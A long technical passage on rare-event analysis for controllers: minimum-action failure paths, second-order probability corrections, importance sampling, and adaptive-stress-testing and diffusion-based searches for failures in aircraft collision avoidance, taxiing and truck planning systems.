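
### A pretrained model in place of the drift

Sometimes there is no usable formula for the drift, but many states have been recorded. In *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling*, Raja, Šípka and colleagues (2025) handle this case for molecules by using generative models already trained to produce realistic molecular shapes. Such a model contains an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log probability density. For a molecule at a fixed temperature, the score is proportional to the force on the atoms, so it can serve as the drift in the Onsager-Machlup action.

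The method first interpolates between two molecular shapes inside the model, because a straight line between atomic positions would pass through impossible shapes. It then adjusts all points of the path together by gradient descent, without changing the model. For alanine dipeptide, a standard test molecule with 22 atoms, a path of 1,000 steps took 10,000 evaluations of the score and 50 minutes. Metadynamics, which pushes a simulation out of places it has already visited, took a million force evaluations and 10 hours. A sampling method that repeatedly re-simulates parts of existing paths took at least a billion evaluations and 100 hours. These figures are per path and exclude training the model. The energy barrier along one path was about 6 kilocalories per mole, in line with the metadynamics result.

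Raja and colleagues also found folding paths for small proteins, with each amino acid reduced to one point. They judged the paths with a statistical model built from very long simulations. Their paths were more often possible under that model than paths from ordinary simulations of up to 100 microseconds. The method still produced plausible paths after they removed 99% of the intermediate shapes from the training data. For 100 four-amino-acid chains that the generative model had not been trained on, the results were competitive with simulations of 50 to 100 nanoseconds.

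The rate estimates were less accurate. In a two-dimensional test landscape, further simulations started from points on the paths gave an estimated transition rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, against a true value of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. The method is also not guaranteed to sample all transition paths in the right proportions.

The obvious counterpart for a controller would be a generative model trained on the states that the closed loop visits, but its score would generally give the wrong drift. In the earlier example, the state spirals in towards the origin at a rate of 1 while rotating at a rate of 2. Its long-run density is the same round bell curve as without the rotation, so the score does not reflect the rotation. A search based on the score would return a straight line outwards and an action of r². This is the correct least action, but the straight line's true action is 2r² because the noise would also have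 to cancel the rotation. Raja and colleagues' formula also omits the product of velocity and drift, which is valid only when the drift is a downhill slope, because the product's contribution then depends only on the endpoints.

For a controller, the search needs a transition model instead, which predicts the next state from the present state and the policy's action. Connecting this model to the policy gives a closed loop that software can differentiate. A model of observations, such as the runway image generator, could supply the noise law. Training data from a good controller contain few states near failure, so the model may be inaccurate where the search goes. Minimising the action will then favour paths that exploit any model error that lowers the action needed to reach failure.

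### Size, local minima and checks

The memory needed to store a path is proportional to its length times the number of variables. For a walking robot with 18 state variables, a path of 1,000 steps takes 18,000 numbers. With a camera that produces 3 million values per image, the disturbances over the same number of steps would fill 12 gigabytes at 4 bytes per value, not counting the memory needed for backpropagation through the network. *Efficient Computation of Instantons for Multi-Dimensional Turbulent Flows with Large Scale Forcing* (2014) saves memory by storing only a projection of the co-state, which works well when the noise acts in few directions. A full Newton method soon becomes impossible because its matrices grow with the square of the number of variables.

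Local minima are a more serious problem than memory limits because they can go unnoticed. Descent stops at the nearest minimum, and the string method failed in 9 of 20 runs even in a plane with only two routes. Restarting from different initial paths helps if a fair share of them lead to the best route. If 55% of random starts lead there, five starts have a 2% chance of all missing it. If only 5% do, 20 starts will all miss it more than a third of the time, and it takes 59 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it. The starts should also differ substantially, for example in which side of the lane the car drifts to first, since many small variations of one path may end at the same minimum.

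Each candidate path should then be checked by feeding its sensor errors, step by step, to the actual policy in the full simulator and seeing whether the run fails. If it does, the action of these errors is an upper limit on the least action for that simulator and noise law, whatever approximations produced the path. If the run narrowly avoids failure, making every error 5% larger raises the action by about 10% and may be enough to cause it. In a chaotic loop, a small discrepancy can send the replay far from the computed path, so the search may have to continue from the replayed run with exact steps.

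A successful replay does not rule out a likelier failure. Soons and colleagues' comparison with random transitions suggests also increasing the noise until ordinary simulation produces failures, then checking whether they cluster around the computed path. In the lane-keeping example, doubling the camera errors raises the chance of finding the car beyond 1 metre at a given moment from 6.5 in a million to about 1.5%, so a few thousand short runs would be enough. The comparison is less direct for a nonlinear policy, which may respond to doubled errors in ways it never responds to normal ones.

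## When the minimum-action path is not the route usually taken

A search can find the true minimum-action path and still give a poor estimate of the failure probability. In the lane-keeping example, the exponential alone gave 75 in a million instead of 6.5. A standard correction removes nearly all of this error, but it does not help when most failures follow another route. This can happen even if every path on that route is less likely than the minimum-action path.

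### The prefactor

Each disturbance trajectory corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per error. The origin is the noise-free run, and the squared distance from the origin is the sum of squared errors. In the lane-keeping example, the final offset is a weighted sum of the errors, so the failing trajectories are all the points beyond a flat boundary. The minimum-action path is the point on that boundary nearest the origin, at a distance r = √19, or about 4.36.

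The number exp(−r²/2) compares the density at that point with the density at the origin. To get a probability, one has to add up the density over all failing trajectories. Going a further distance y past the boundary multiplies the density by about exp(−ry), so only a layer about 1/r thick matters, and the sum comes to

exp(−r²/2) / (r√(2π)).

The prefactor is therefore 1/(r√(2π)), or 0.092, and the corrected estimate is 6.9 in a million, about 5% too high.

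With a nonlinear policy the boundary may curve. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*, give the general formula. Let F be the outcome of a run as a function of its errors, with failure when F reaches a threshold. For noise of strength 1 the estimate is

P ≈ exp(−I) / √(4πI · det(1 − A)),

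where I is the least action. The matrix A holds the second derivatives of F at the minimum-action path, restricted to directions perpendicular to the path and multiplied by the rate at which the least action rises with the threshold (19 in the lane-keeping example). Each eigenvalue μ of A multiplies the probability by 1/√(1 − μ). If μ is positive, the boundary bends towards the origin in that direction and more failing trajectories lie close by. Slight bending in many directions adds up: with μ = 0.1 in each of 100 directions, the probability is 194 times higher.

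Structural engineers have long used the same formula, which they call the "second-order reliability method", and they call the nearest failing point the design point. Schorlepp and colleagues extend the formula to whole paths in continuous time. They tested it on a system with two state variables that failed about once in 120,000 runs. About 12 million simulations gave a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 10.0 in a million for the failure probability, and the formula gave 8.9 in a million. The exponential alone would have given about 98 in a million.

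For a long path, A is too large to store. Schorlepp and colleagues instead compute the product of A with a disturbance, which takes one forward and one backward pass of linearised equations. A standard routine uses such products to find the largest eigenvalues. In the test, 200 eigenvalues out of about 4,000 were enough. Software that can differentiate a policy and its simulator can do the same for a learned controller. As with shooting, a ReLU policy causes trouble, because the calculation misses any bending caused by its kinks.

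The mean time to failure has a different prefactor. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) review the formulas for it in *Computing large deviation prefactors of stochastic dynamical systems based on machine learning*. In the continuous version of the lane-keeping example, this prefactor is 5.6, so the mean time to failure is 5.6 × exp(10), or about 123,000 steps. Li and colleagues also train a neural network to compute the quasipotential, the path and the prefactor together, but they tested it only on a system with two state variables.

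### Ordinary noise plus a small push

Suppose a camera image has 4,096 pixels, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the policy makes a fatal error when the image crosses a flat boundary 0.43 from the clean image. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary affects whether the image crosses it. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1 regardless of the number of pixels, so the boundary is 4.3 standard deviations away and the probability of crossing it is about 9 in a million. The full noise vector has a typical length of 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4, about fifteen times the distance to the boundary.

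The minimum-action failure is a clean image plus a faint pattern of length 0.43, or about 0.007 per pixel. This camera would practically never produce an image that clean. A real failing image contains the faint pattern but looks like any other noisy image, because the pattern only raises the noise length from 6.40 to about 6.41. An alarm that measures total noise would therefore miss the failure, but one that measures how strongly the noise matches the pattern could detect it.

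*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that trained image classifiers behave much like this flat-boundary model. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level at which the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the smallest change to the image that caused an error. For most images, the two were related roughly as a flat boundary predicts. The largest departure came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted. Because the study tested classifiers on single images, it supports the flat-boundary model for one reading but not for a closed loop over many steps.

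Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. If independent normal errors cause failure with probability 6.5 in a million, at least half of all disturbance trajectories lie within 4.36 standard deviations of a failing one. This distance is measured from a typical noisy run, so it doesn't limit how far the nearest failure can be from the noise-free run.

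Errors spread over time behave like errors spread over pixels. In 1,000 steps of the lane-keeping example, the squared errors add up to about 1,000, give or take 45. They add up to about 1,020 in runs that end in failure, but to only 19 along the minimum-action path. The path does describe the average failing run. Five steps before the car reaches 1 metre, its position on the path is 0.59 metres, and real runs scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.19 metres. Twenty steps before, its position on the path is 0.12 metres and the standard deviation is 0.23 metres, so the early part of the path is a poor guide to any individual failure.

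Malsom and Pinski (2018), in *Pinned Brownian Bridges in the Continuous-Time Limit*, simulated a particle in a landscape with two equally deep wells. Of a million runs of 1,000 steps each, 0.26% crossed the barrier between the wells. The runs that crossed had actions indistinguishable from those of the runs that did not. This is expected because the action of a noisy run is half the sum of 1,000 squared normal errors, which is about 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. Crossing the barrier requires only about 4 more if time is unlimited, and somewhat more than that in a run this short. Malsom and Pinski conclude that crossings are rare because few noise sequences are coherent enough to push the particle over the barrier, and that no single path should be called the most probable.

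An engineer can use the minimum-action path to generate realistic failures. *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, failures near the minimum are normally distributed along the failure boundary and exponentially distributed in how far they go past it. In the lane-keeping example, the engineer draws a sequence of ordinary errors, removes the part that lies along the minimum-action path, and adds the path itself, enlarged by a random amount that averages about 5%. Replaying a few hundred such sequences shows what failures would look like in a real camera's log.

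### The dispute over the Onsager-Machlup path

Malsom and Pinski also give an example where minimising the Onsager-Machlup functional selects the wrong route. A particle can travel between two wells through a wide, direct channel or a narrow, curved one, and the barrier in the narrow channel is about 42% higher. With the temperature set to a quarter of the lower barrier, the difference in height alone makes the wide channel more than five times as likely, and their simulations confirmed that particles took it more often. The path that minimises the functional nevertheless goes through the narrow channel. It also lingers at two places that don't correspond to any feature of the landscape.

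The cause is the divergence term, which favours paths that spend more time between steep walls. Suppose two channels have the same barrier and the same shape lengthwise, but one has walls of stiffness 10 and the other is wider, with walls of stiffness 1. For a path that spends 5 units of time in the channel, the divergence term favours the stiff channel by a factor of exp(22.5), or about 6 billion. But according to the prefactor formula that Li and colleagues use for crossing a saddle, particles take the wide channel about three times as often (√10) when the noise is weak. The functional measures only how well a thin tube holds its particles. A tube in the stiff channel holds them better, but the wide channel has room for many more such tubes side by side.

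Long durations make the problem worse. In *Γ-Limit for Transition Paths of Maximal Probability*, Pinski, Stuart and Theil (2018) let the duration grow in proportion to 1/ε as the noise strength ε shrinks, so that the divergence term does not shrink relative to the action. In this limit, the minimising path jumps between points where the drift is zero, and tends to rest where the landscape's curvatures have the largest sum. That point can be a saddle, which a real particle would soon leave. They warn of "potential pitfalls" in using the functional to compute transition paths.

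*Gaussian Approximations for Transition Paths in Brownian Dynamics* (Lu, Stuart and Weber, 2016) attributes these effects to the order of two limits. The Onsager-Machlup functional is derived by shrinking the tube around a path before weakening the noise. This order leaves out entropy, which here means the number of similar paths that share a route.

One remedy is to replace the single path with a normal distribution over paths, with a mean path and a covariance that describes the spread around it. The best choice is the normal distribution that differs least from the true one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. As the noise weakens, the quantity to minimise splits into two parts. One is the Freidlin-Wentzell action of the mean path, and the other penalises a mean path that spends time at saddles or hilltops. This method gives wide channels more weight than the action alone does,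 because the covariance can spread out in them. But a single normal distribution has only one mean path, so it can't represent two separate routes.

Both criticisms are consistent with the theorem about thin tubes, because the centre of the most probable thin tube need not be the route that most runs take. As the noise tends to zero over a fixed duration, the two functionals agree, and the probability that a failing run stays within any chosen distance of the minimum-action path tends to one, provided that path is unique. A search over sensor errors has no divergence term, so it avoids the artefact, but if the noise isn't weak it can still select a narrow route instead of a much broader one whose action is only slightly higher.

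How weak the noise must be for the minimum-action path to predict the usual route depends on the system. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden simulated an epidemic in which 17.5% of the population is normally infected, and looked for runs that reached 20%. At noise strength 1, reaching 20% was not rare, and the minimum-action path had no predictive power. At strength 0.01, the runs that reached 20% clearly followed the path.

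### Several routes and broad bundles

Suppose a controller has one route to failure with an action of 9.5 and twenty others with an action of 11, all with the same prefactor. Each of the twenty is 22% as likely as the first route, but together they account for 82% of failures. Halving the noise raises the actions to 38 and 44, and the twenty routes then account for only 5% of failures. The minimum-action path is the same at both noise levels, so calculating it doesn't show which case applies.

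A failure can also have no distinct route. Suppose the policy with the 4,096-pixel camera also fails whenever the total length of the noise exceeds 6.6, perhaps because it was trained on cleaner images. The smallest noise that causes this second kind of failure is much larger than the faint pattern, but vastly more noise patterns cause it.

| Type of failure | Least action, noise 0.1 | Probability, noise 0.1 | Probability, noise 0.05 |
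|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern of length 0.43 | 9.2 | 9 in a million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Total noise longer than 6.6 | 2,178 | 0.24% | below 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ |

At a noise level of 0.1, the second type is almost 300 times as common as the first, although its least action is more than 200 times as large. Halving the noise makes the second type negligible, as the theory predicts. Minimising the action would return the first type, the faint pattern, at both noise levels.

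Schorlepp and colleagues assume a single minimiser but note that the method extends to several. If the routes are well separated, one can add their probabilities, so a search should keep every distinct local minimum whose action is within a few units of the lowest.

*Sphere sampling method*, from the engineering software OpenTURNS, describes the Strong Maximum Test, which draws random points on a sphere around the origin to check directly that the design point is the true one and has no near rival. This works with a handful of variables. In the lane-keeping example with 50 errors, fewer than one in 10¹⁸ random points would fail on a sphere with a radius 10% larger than the distance to failure, so the test would find no rivals even if there were many. For long disturbance trajectories, the earlier check of simulating with enlarged noise is more informative, although it overstates the share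 of failures that depend on a large total amount of noise.

### Whether the nearest failure matters in high dimension

Structural engineers have argued over the same problem since Katafygiotis and Zuev published *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* in 2008. When N is large, nearly all draws of N standard normal variables lie in a thin shell, which they called the Important Ring, about √N from the origin. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) summarises their conclusion that, for strongly nonlinear problems in high dimension, choosing a suitable sampling distribution around the design point is practically impossible.

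Breitung, in *MCMC Enhanced FORM Estimates and Subset Simulation* (2020), objects that their main example contains an error. It has 1,000 standard normal variables, and failure means that

x₁ + 0.025 (x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀²) < 20.27.

Katafygiotis and Zuev took the point with x₁ = −20.27 and all other values zero as the design point, meaning the failing point nearest the origin. But the origin also satisfies the inequality that defines failure, so the design point is the origin, and Breitung dismisses every argument based on the example.

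He is right about the definition, but an estimate based on the nearest failure does even worse on the corrected example. The squares of 999 standard normal variables add up to about 999, so the left side is usually near 25, and fewer than one draw in a thousand fails. A controller like this would nearly always work with noise, even though the least action is zero because it would fail without any.

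Breitung's other argument is stronger. He accepts that second-order estimates get worse as the dimension grows, but says that this calls for better approximations and does not make design points irrelevant. The design point shows what causes the failures, which a simulation that returns only a probability cannot do. So the minimum-action path may be worth computing for the weakness it exposes in a controller, even if another method has to estimate the probability.

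Katsevich and Katsevich work out when the second-order estimate holds. Let λ be twice the least action and let d be one less than the number of noise variables. In general, d² must be much smaller than λ, and they construct an example to show that the condition can't be weakened for every boundary. In another of their examples the boundary departs from a flat one only in fourth-order terms, and the estimate has to be multiplied by

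1 − (d² + 2d + 24)/(24λ) + …

With λ = 19, as in the lane-keeping example, the correction is 32% for d = 10. For d = 20 it exceeds 100%, so the estimate is useless. If the boundary is flat, the error is only about 1/λ for any d, which is the 5% found earlier.

A run of 50 steps with the 128-pixel taxiing camera has 6,400 noise variables, so the general condition would require an action far above 20 million. The estimate can still be good if the boundary bends in only a few of the 6,400 directions. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) describes a method that looks for such a small set of directions and builds its sampling distribution in them instead of in the full space. This approach seems promising if a policy responds to only a few features of an image, but an engineer would have to check how many directions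 matter for each controller.

### Importance sampling around the path

Simulation can correct the estimate without assuming anything about curvature. Importance sampling adds the errors of the minimum-action path to ordinary random errors, so that failures become common. It then weights each failing run by the probability density of its errors under the ordinary noise divided by their density under the shifted noise. In the lane-keeping example, half of the shifted runs fail, and about 500 shifted runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 10%. Plain simulation would need about 15 million runs.

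Now suppose the car also fails if it goes 1 metre to the left. The true probability doubles to 13 in a million, but runs shifted to the right almost never fail on the left. The chance of seeing one such failure in 500 runs is below 10⁻¹⁵. The estimate is still 6.5 in a million with a standard error of about 10%, and nothing in the results indicates that half of the failures are missing.

In theory the method has no bias, because any left-hand failure would be given a weight of at least 2 trillion. But no practical number of runs would include one. These rare, enormous weights make the variance per run about 7 trillion times that of plain simulation. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden also warn that shifting the noise along a fixed minimum-action path can do worse than plain simulation as the noise weakens.

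One remedy is to recompute the path during the run. If the car drifts left, the lowest-action failure from its new position is on the left, and the shift in the noise changes direction. This requires many minimisations per run, which may take a lot of computation with a large network. A precaution that takes less computation is to draw each run at random from a mixture that includes every known route and some ordinary noise. If one run in ten uses ordinary noise, no weight can exceed 10. An unknown route then contributes about as much to the variance as in a plain simulation with a tenth as many runs, although a small sample can still miss that route entirely.

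With many noise variables, the spread of the sampling distribution matters as much as its centre. *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (2002) found that distributions centred on design points remain usable if their covariance stays close to that of the original noise. Distributions fitted to random preliminary samples generally do not work. With 4,096 pixels, a spread 10% too large in every direction multiplies the number of runs needed by about 10²⁷. One should therefore shift the noise along the path but leave its spread almost unchanged.

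Breitung proposes a correction that doesn't use weights. It starts from the flat boundary through the design point, for which the failure probability is known exactly. One Markov chain, a sampler that moves in small random steps, explores the region beyond this flat boundary, and another explores the true failure set. Suppose 40% of the first chain's points are real failures and 10% of the second chain's points lie beyond the flat boundary. The true failure probability is then four times the flat-boundary probability (0.4/0.1). The 10% also means that nine in ten failures lie outside the region derived from the minimum-action path. But a chain that starts at the path may never reach a separate route, so the second chain needs starting points from several different failures.

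## Tests on controllers: searching simulators for the likeliest failure

Mixture sampling and Markov chains both need several known failures to start from. Engineers who test aircraft and driving software have developed ways to find such failures, mostly without using the word "action". Their best-known method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. The method needs no derivatives of the simulator or the controller, so it also works on compiled software whose internal state is hidden.

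### Adaptive stress testing

The agent is an adversary that chooses the disturbances. In the formulation of Lee and colleagues, training repeats the following loop:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting state.
2. Let the adversary choose a disturbance, such as a sensor error, and advance the simulator by one step.
3. Pay the adversary the logarithm of that disturbance's probability density.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the system fails or time runs out.
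5. After a failure, pay a fixed bonus, which may be zero. Otherwise subtract the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.
6. Adjust the adversary towards the choices that earned more, and start again.

The rewards in step 3 add up to the log-density of the whole disturbance trajectory. In the lane-keeping example, the log-density of an error nₖ is −½nₖ² − 0.92. Among failing runs of a given length, the adversary therefore gets the highest total reward from the run with the smallest ½ Σ nₖ², which is the discrete action. Adaptive stress testing and action minimisation solve the same problem and differ only in how they search.

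The equivalence depends on the rewards in step 5. Suppose the bonus is zero and the miss distance is in metres. Leaving the constant 0.92 aside, an adversary that adds no noise loses 1, while one that produces the likeliest failure loses 9.5, so the adversary does best by adding no noise. If the penalty is a multiple of the miss distance, the multiple has to be at least 19, the final co-state found earlier. Testers usually choose much larger values to be safe.

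The constant matters too, because runs end as soon as the system fails and so differ in length. If the penalty for each step is ½nₖ² + 0.92, the best failure from the lane centre takes only seven steps and has an action of 12.3 instead of 9.5. The constant also depends on the unit of measurement. With camera errors in kilometres, the density is so high that each extra step can add about 6 to the adversary's reward, so the adversary does best by delaying the failure as long as possible. Using −½nₖ² alone as the reward for each step removes both problems.

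Some versions change the reward in a way that changes which path scores best. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a single adversary to cover a range of starting positions and speeds for a car approaching a pedestrian. At each step they subtract the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single error is its size in standard deviations, instead of half its square. In the lane-keeping example, the sizes of the errors on the minimum-action path add up to 19. A single error of 10 at the last step subtracts only 10, so it scores better under this reward, although its probability density is lower by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Subtracting half the squared distance would restore the minimum-action path.

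### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program. The adversary could not see the program's internal state, so it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Each seed always produces the same disturbance, so replaying a list of seeds reproduces the run. The adversary picked seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences, returns most often to the branches with the highest rewards so far, and completes each run with random seeds.

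The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and the simulated sensors had no noise. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain Monte Carlo simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

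In several of the three-aircraft failures, the software instructed all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft came closer without gaining vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required a pilot to fly against the instruction for several seconds before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do.

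A differential version of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 near-collisions that ACAS X allowed and its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. With the roles reversed, it found 39. The same comparison could check whether retraining a neural network has introduced new failures.

The search settings make it unlikely that these paths have the least action. At each branching point, the search tries at most about 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, where N is the number of visits. After the 2,000 runs of a two-aircraft search, the first step has about 320 seeds with an average of six runs each. Unless the search concentrates heavily on a few branches, it can compare alternatives for only the first few of up to 50 steps, and the rest of the best path is a random continuation that happened to turn out well.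 The search also cannot improve a disturbance by adjusting it slightly, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. In the lane-keeping example, such a search would leave ordinary random errors in the early steps, where the minimum-action path has almost none.

### A neural network that steers from images

The taxiing aircraft of Julian and colleagues does have a learned controller, and the adversary alters its camera images. Random alterations were too weak to push the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre line, even when the researchers tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and used the most misleading one. They therefore used only the most misleading pattern for each limit on pixel changes. The network verification tool Marabou computed these patterns, and the adversary chose only the limit and which way to turn the rudder.

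When the adversary could only choose between full left and full right, the search found no failure at a limit of 2.7%, just below the 2.8% of the 26-image failure described earlier. At 3.5%, it found a failure in which the aircraft turned right and then sharply left. Steering left at every step was not enough to make the aircraft leave the taxiway. With more choices of strength, the search found a failure in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centre line, going further each time. The ocean model described earlier failed in a similar way, after several well-timed pushes.

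In these failures, the patterns darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge, and the network was easiest to mislead in the gaps between the painted dashes of the centre line. When the researchers replayed the adversary from other starting points, only runs that crossed the centre line in a gap reached the edge.

Tree search can also miss the likeliest failure. At the 3.5% limit with two choices per step, it found a failure of 21 images with a log-likelihood of −147.9. With six choices per step, including the original two, it could still have found that failure but returned one of 46 images with a log-likelihood of −249.5. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the reward of each choice, did better with six choices, reaching −166.7, but its failure was still less likely than the 21-image one.

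### Sampling failures with gradients

A sampler is designed to draw failures in proportion to their probability, so it can reveal broad routes that a minimiser would miss. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a disturbance trajectory as the position of a particle in a landscape whose height is the action plus a penalty for missing the failure set. The sampler gives the particle a random push, lets it roll for a while, and records its final position, subject to a test that corrects for numerical error. It computes the slope of the landscape with the same backward pass through the simulator and policy that a minimiser would use. With friction and no random pushes, the particle would settle at a local minimum of the penalised action.

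Delecki and colleagues (2023) applied this to the neural network that balances a pendulum. Disturbance torques made the network fail in 98% of the samples, compared with 0.3% of plain random runs. Even counting the time spent computing gradients, the sampler produced about seven times as many failures per second as random runs did. The ratio was about nine in the pedestrian test and two and a half for the lunar lander.

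The lander example is the closest published work to a minimum-action calculation for a learned controller. The lander's policy is a neural network, the disturbances are errors in its sensor readings, and the gradients pass through the whole loop, including the filter that estimates its state. Failure means hitting the ground at more than 6 metres per second. In the most likely type of failure, small altitude errors first make the lander appear slightly closer to the ground than it is. Larger errors then make it appear higher than it is, just when it needs more thrust.

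The sampler found the pendulum's failures in the wrong proportions. Its failures had an average log-likelihood of −24.7, compared with −18.4 for failures from plain random simulation, which produces them in the correct proportions by construction. The pendulum could fall either way, and the sampler's averages for the two directions were −28.1 and −17.4. These figures imply that about two thirds of its samples fell in the less likely direction, whereas nearly all the failures from random simulation were probably in the other. This is likely because a chain of samples seldom crosses from one direction to the other, so the proportions depend on where the ten chains started.

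### Sampling failures with diffusion models

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) avoids gradients through the simulator by training a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The method first draws disturbance trajectories from the noise model, simulates them, and keeps the 30% or 50% that come closest to failure. The diffusion model is trained on these and then directed to generate trajectories that come closer still. The process repeats until enough of the generated trajectories fail.

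The study compared the results with 1,000 genuine failures from plain simulation for each of five test problems. For a lunar lander with hand-written control rules, collecting these failures took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. After training, 67% of the diffusion model's trajectories made this lander fail, and 88% of the genuine failures had a generated one nearby. Adaptive stress testing caused failure more often, in 91% of runs, but its failures were near only 3% of the genuine ones. For an F-16's ground-avoidance system, with 1,200 disturbance variables, the diffusion model's failures were near 98% of the genuine ones, compared with 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

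Adaptive stress testing looks for a single path, so low coverage is expected and does not indicate whether it found the likeliest one. But these figures show that its output poorly represents how the system usually fails. None of the five systems had a learned controller.

The diffusion method does not guarantee correct proportions either. It keeps trajectories that come close to failure, but does not correct for how often the model now generates them compared with the original noise. Its accuracy therefore has to be checked against failures found in random runs, which is possible only if they are not too rare. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) ran this check on a rule-based car at an intersection, with errors in its readings of another car's position and speed. In the rarest of four scenarios, 707 million random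 runs produced 1,028 collisions. The diffusion model caused a collision in 21% of its runs, and 80% of the collisions from random runs had a generated one nearby. In another scenario, it caused collisions in fewer than 1% of its runs and covered only 43% of those found in random runs.

### What gradients add

Most commercial simulators cannot supply gradients, so it matters how much a search loses without them. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, compared two samplers that propose random changes to the disturbance and then accept or reject them. The only difference is that one also shifts each proposal in the direction of the gradient. The researchers used the failures to improve the controller and then counted how often it failed in 1,000 random tests, so their results measure the search and the repair together.

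In tasks without cameras, such as keeping a swarm of drones connected in wind, gradients led to safer designs. The wind field alone had 1,280 uncertain numbers, and gradients help in a space that large. In the tasks with cameras, which used neural networks with 64,000 to 266,000 parameters, plain gradient descent did no better than a method without gradients. The researchers suspect this is because image gradients become unreliable when one object hides another. Their gradient-based sampler still did well because its accept-or-reject step discards many of the bad moves that unreliable gradients cause.

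Computing gradients also multiplied the time per run by 2.5 in a highway task, by 3 at an intersection and by more than 4 for a drone among obstacles. Across the whole study, gradients at best halved the number of iterations, so they would save no time overall on these three tasks. They would be worth computing there only if they led to better failures.

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, give a condition under which gradients are certain to help. The log-density of the noise must curve more strongly far from its centre than the cost function does anywhere. When this holds, the number of sampling steps grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of disturbance variables. The log-density of standard normal noise has a curvature of 1. The cost function's curvature would be vastly larger in the chaotic walking robots described earlier, where slopes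 can reach 10⁷⁰, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

Dawson and Fan also describe a way to combine sampling and minimising, which they call quenching. They stop the random moves for the last few rounds, so that each sample moves to the nearest optimum. For a controller, one could sample first to find several distinct routes to failure and then minimise the action from each. The result would then depend less on a single first guess.

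### A commercial truck planner

The most realistic of these tests is the July 2026 truck study by Warner and colleagues, although its planner uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned policy. In it, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. Along the road, the error in that vehicle's perceived position has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres per metre of distance. Across the road, the standard deviation is 20 centimetres plus about 6 millimetres per metre of distance. The study treats this distribution as an upper bound on the errors of a real sensor.

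After a run without a collision, the adversary in adaptive stress testing lost 5,000 points plus 1,000 per unit of miss distance.

| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

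The method designed to find the likeliest failures found much less likely ones than the sampler did. The sampler's failures include ordinary random noise at every step, which lowers their likelihood. The minimum-action path leaves this noise out, as in the lane-keeping example, so a search that had found the truck's likeliest failure should have scored well above −1,491. The method therefore fell short by more than the difference between the two scores. Different collision times could explain part of the gap, since each total covers only the steps before the collision, but probably not all of it.

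The adversary had probably not finished learning. Its collisions averaged −4,506 during training and −2,870 in the tests. In a preliminary comparison of settings, with 300 runs each, the average ranged from −1,186 to −7,513, depending on the learning rate, the penalties and other details. The two settings with the best averages caused collisions in only 3% of runs. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, also rewards randomness in the adversary's choices, which can add noise that isn't needed to cause the failure.

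The diffusion sampler's low collision rate may also be due to short training. It learned from two batches of 500 runs, whereas the lunar lander test used 100,000. Its average log-probability in the tests is based on about nine collisions, although the collisions during training had nearly the same average, −1,496.

The 94.6% figure also overstates how much adaptive stress testing discovered. Warner and colleagues report mode collapse, in which the adversary repeated one pattern with small variations. The same adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs when they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer, and in all 100 when they moved it 5 metres further away. Statistically, 300 of its failures fell into three groups, which differed mainly in the errors along the road. The average pattern of each group, replayed as a disturbance, caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

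These patterns also suggest that the search had not reached the minimum. A collision required errors to the left, but the adversary first added errors to the right. Warner and colleagues consider the rightward errors unnecessary, but a minimum-action path can include a push away from failure, as in the ocean model. Removing the rightward errors and replaying the run would show whether they were needed. If the truck still crashed, the shortened disturbance would have a smaller action.

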